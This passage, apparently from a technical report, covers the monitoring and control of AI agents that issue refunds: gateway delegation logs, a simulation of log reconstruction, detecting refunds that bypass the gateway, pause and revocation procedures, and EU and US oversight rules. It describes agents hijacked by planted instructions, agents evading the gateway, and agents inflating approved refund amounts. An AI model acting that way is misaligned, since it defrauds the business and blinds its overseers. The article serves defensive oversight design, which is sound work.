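A gateway creates the delegation's identifier and ties it to the authenticated customer. It treats any labels from the agent as hints, since a hijacked agent could otherwise attribute its actions to somebody else's task. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unknown. The paper uses "gateway" broadly, so a sidecar or a library in the harness could also do this.

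If the support agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can get its own delegation, with a field that identifies the parent delegation. An investigator can then retrieve everything done under the original task. An ordinary session number isn't enough for this, because retries can open several sessions for one delegation, and a sub-agent's session may have no link to the first.

The format records little about what an action means or the reasons for it. It requires the time, event, delegation, person, agent, tool and a general verb, but makes the order number and outcome optional. It has no dedicated fields for the amount, the verdict or the rule. The basic verbs are "read", "write", "share" and "invoke", so a refund and a harmless test script could both appear as "invoke". The shop would need to add the amount, the verdict, the rule's version and the earlier refund total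 that the check used.

The record also does not show whether the customer wanted the action. If a planted instruction causes a refund, the record attributes the refund to the delegation that was active at the time.

### What the tests measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, running each of three workflows 3,000 times. One workflow read from several tools in parallel, one used sub-agents, and one involved many retries. They compared three ways to reconstruct delegations without the new identifier: by trace, by time window, and by trace and time window combined with the user, agent and tool. Only 60 to 80% of events had trace identifiers.

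They counted how many groupings fitted the log, and what share of a delegation's events each method found. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of the share in brackets:

| | Trace | Time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads, possible groupings | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads, events found | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Sub-agents, possible groupings | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
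| Sub-agents, events found | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retries, possible groupings | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries, events found | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

In the paper's text, 10,856 is the result for the trace method and 79% is the result for the combination, but the results table lists both figures under the time window.

The trace method's results are the most worrying for an investigator because it usually returned a single answer, but for parallel reads and retries that answer left out about 95% of the delegation's events. The median delegation was spread over 35 unconnected chains of calls for parallel reads and 55 for retries.

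The combination's 100% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that put every event in the log into one group would also find all of a delegation's events. The paper doesn't report how many events each method included wrongly. The sub-agent test was also easier than intended, because each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. Real sub-agents often run in separate systems that break the trace.

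With the new identifier, there was one possible grouping and the share found was 100%. Both results follow from the design, because the gateway had recorded the answer. They apply only to calls the gateway covered, and the simulation set coverage at 80%.

The small real test ran each workflow 50 times through a working gateway and produced about 70,000 events. The new fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, which would add about 247 MB of storage a day at a million calls a day. The gateway took an extra 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 at the 95th percentile. Searches took about as long as before but were simpler to write, needing 1 to 3 steps instead of 6 to 14. Mishra and Sharad counted those steps themselves and didn't time any analysts, so the saving in working hours is unknown.

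### When a silent log means something

Suppose the gateway's log contains no refunds by the marketing agent in March. The agent may have made none, it may have made some by another route, or the logging may have failed. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their records give "no direct signal" of actions that bypass the gateway. An investigator can only notice that an expected tool is missing from the log.

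They argue that an empty log is itself a clue, so an agent that evades the check can still be noticed. That works if the shop expects the agent to use the tool. But the marketing agent has no reason to issue refunds, so an auditor would expect its log to be empty whether or not it found another way to issue them.

An empty gateway log is evidence that an agent made no requests only where those requests must go through the gateway. If the refund service rejects every connection that doesn't come from the gateway, an empty log indicates that no refunds went through that service. It doesn't rule out other ways of moving money, and as Toyoda and colleagues found, coverage depends on where the control sits. The shop also has to rule out a logging failure, as happened at PayPal, which lost usage events without warning until it moved them to its proxy's access log. Numbering the entries makes gaps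 visible, and a test refund every hour confirms that the log is still recording.

The best check uses a record that the agents and the gateway can't influence. The payment provider's statement lists every refund that moved money. If the statement has 412 refunds for a day and the shop's log has 409, the shop needs to investigate the three-refund difference. Comparing the two every night would reveal refunds that bypassed the gateway and so never appeared in its log, but only after the money had gone.

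### Pausing, approving and withdrawing authority

People overseeing agents need to be able to pause one agent or all of them, hold a single call for approval, and withdraw an agent's authority. The four designs handle these differently:

| | Pause | Hold for approval | Withdraw authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | One switch covers every tool behind it, for one agent or all | Can hold the call, but has few order details to show a manager | Can stop using its stored credentials for that agent at once |
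| Per-tool checks | One switch per tool, which can stop every caller of that tool | Can store the request along with the order's full history | Every tool needs the update |
| Policy engine | One new rule, effective wherever a component queries the engine | Can answer that approval is needed, but can't hold the call | One changed rule or fact, subject to cached decisions |
| Local proxies | One rule for all proxies, but a proxy out of contact keeps the old one | Can query an outside service, but a long wait ties up the connection | A new rule or an expired certificate, proxy by proxy |

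The gateway is the most convenient place to pause an agent that uses 20 tools. If the fault is in the refunds, a switch in the refund service is better because it stops every agent, script and member of staff from issuing them at once.

None of these switches stops the agent's own program or the scripts on its machine. To stop them, the shop has to halt the harness and shut down the container where the scripts run. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's human oversight article, describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". For the support agent, a safe state means that no refund is left half finished.

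So a pause has to deal with work already under way:

| Where the work is | What happens if the shop only blocks new calls | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is choosing its next step | It continues, and the gateway refuses its calls | Halt the harness |
| A refund is waiting for a manager | The manager can still approve it | Freeze the request |
| The refund service has reserved the amount but not sent it | The money goes out | Check for a pause just before payment, then release the reservation |
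| The payment provider has accepted the refund | The money goes out | Record the outcome and pursue any wrong payment separately |
| A script has scheduled a job for tonight | The job runs tonight | Delete the job |

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because shutting down the container may not stop them. After any pause, somebody should go through the list of unfinished orders, because a customer may have received the money or the email, but not both.

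The refund service is usually the best place to hold a refund for approval, because it can keep the request in its database through a restart. The harness can add the conversation, which the manager may need to judge whether the complaint is genuine. Whichever component holds the request, the approval should expire after a set time and cover one exact order, amount and recipient. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a refund of 300 pounds and then send 3,000. The service should also repeat its ordinary checks before paying.

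Approval also takes time. If 200 refunds a day need approval and each takes two minutes to review properly, a manager would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day on them. The manager would probably start approving them unread. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of this tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Raising the limit so that the manager reviews only 20 difficult cases may give better oversight than sending all 200.

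Withdrawing authority goes further than pausing, because the agent should not be able to resume. The shop may want to end one customer's delegation, remove the agent's right to issue refunds or cancel all its credentials. Ending a delegation should also end the sub-agents' delegations, which the parent field in Mishra and Sharad's record makes easy to find. Because the record can't revoke anything, the gateway or the refund service has to check that a delegation is still valid before each refund. Otherwise, a cached decision or an unexpired token would let refunds continue. The shop must also cancel pending approvals, or a manager could approve a refund for an agent that has already lost its authority.

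### Who may change the rules and the logs

Suppose one engineer administers both the gateway and its log. At 2 pm the engineer raises the refund limit to 2,000 pounds and has the support agent refund 1,800 pounds to a friend. At 2:05 the engineer restores the limit and deletes the log entries. Each step needs only the access a gateway administrator might ordinarily have, and afterwards the gateway holds no evidence of any of them.

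The shop can prevent this by dividing the work. The finance department proposes a change to the limit, and a second person approves it. The platform team installs the approved rule but can't alter stored log entries. The log administrator can't change rules or issue refunds, and the auditor has read-only access. No agent should hold any of these roles. The log should include rule changes, pauses and approvals as well as refunds, because an auditor can't check an entry that cites the 200-pound limit without knowing what the limit was that day.

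A company with one engineer can't staff all of these roles. It can still keep the log with an outside provider, under the owner's account, and give the engineer's systems permission only to add entries. This costs little and removes the easiest way to hide misuse.

Anyone on duty should be able to trigger the emergency pause, but resuming should require a second person, who can check that the cause is gone.

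### The EU's rules and the US companies' deadlines

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organization that uses the system monitor its operation.

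aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log, so the choice depends on the system's purpose and risks. Technical standards may eventually narrow that choice, but by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated).

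Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it. The provider can build these measures into the system, leave them for the user's organization to implement, or do both. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. According to one of the Act's recitals (statements of its aims), quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints it cannot override. This supports keeping the refund rules where the agent cannot change them.

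These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the European Parliament gives two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 12 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III areas. An agent that handles refunds for coffee machines probably falls outside these areas, but the same harness and gateway could fall under the rules if the shop used them to screen job applicants.

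The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains voluntary commitments with much earlier deadlines. Its parties are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers, which separate duties across a whole company. Companies set up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

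The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

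The controls concern the developers' own frontier models, so the commitments place no duty on companies that use them. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is also a familiar problem with agents.

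Neither the EU articles nor the published US commitments require a gateway. A company could meet Article 12 with automatic logs in its harness, its tools or a proxy, and Article 14 expressly allows measures in more than one place. A gateway with a good log and a pause switch would help meet both articles, but it would not by itself satisfy Article 14 if the people in charge could block the agent's calls but not bring its unfinished work to a safe state.
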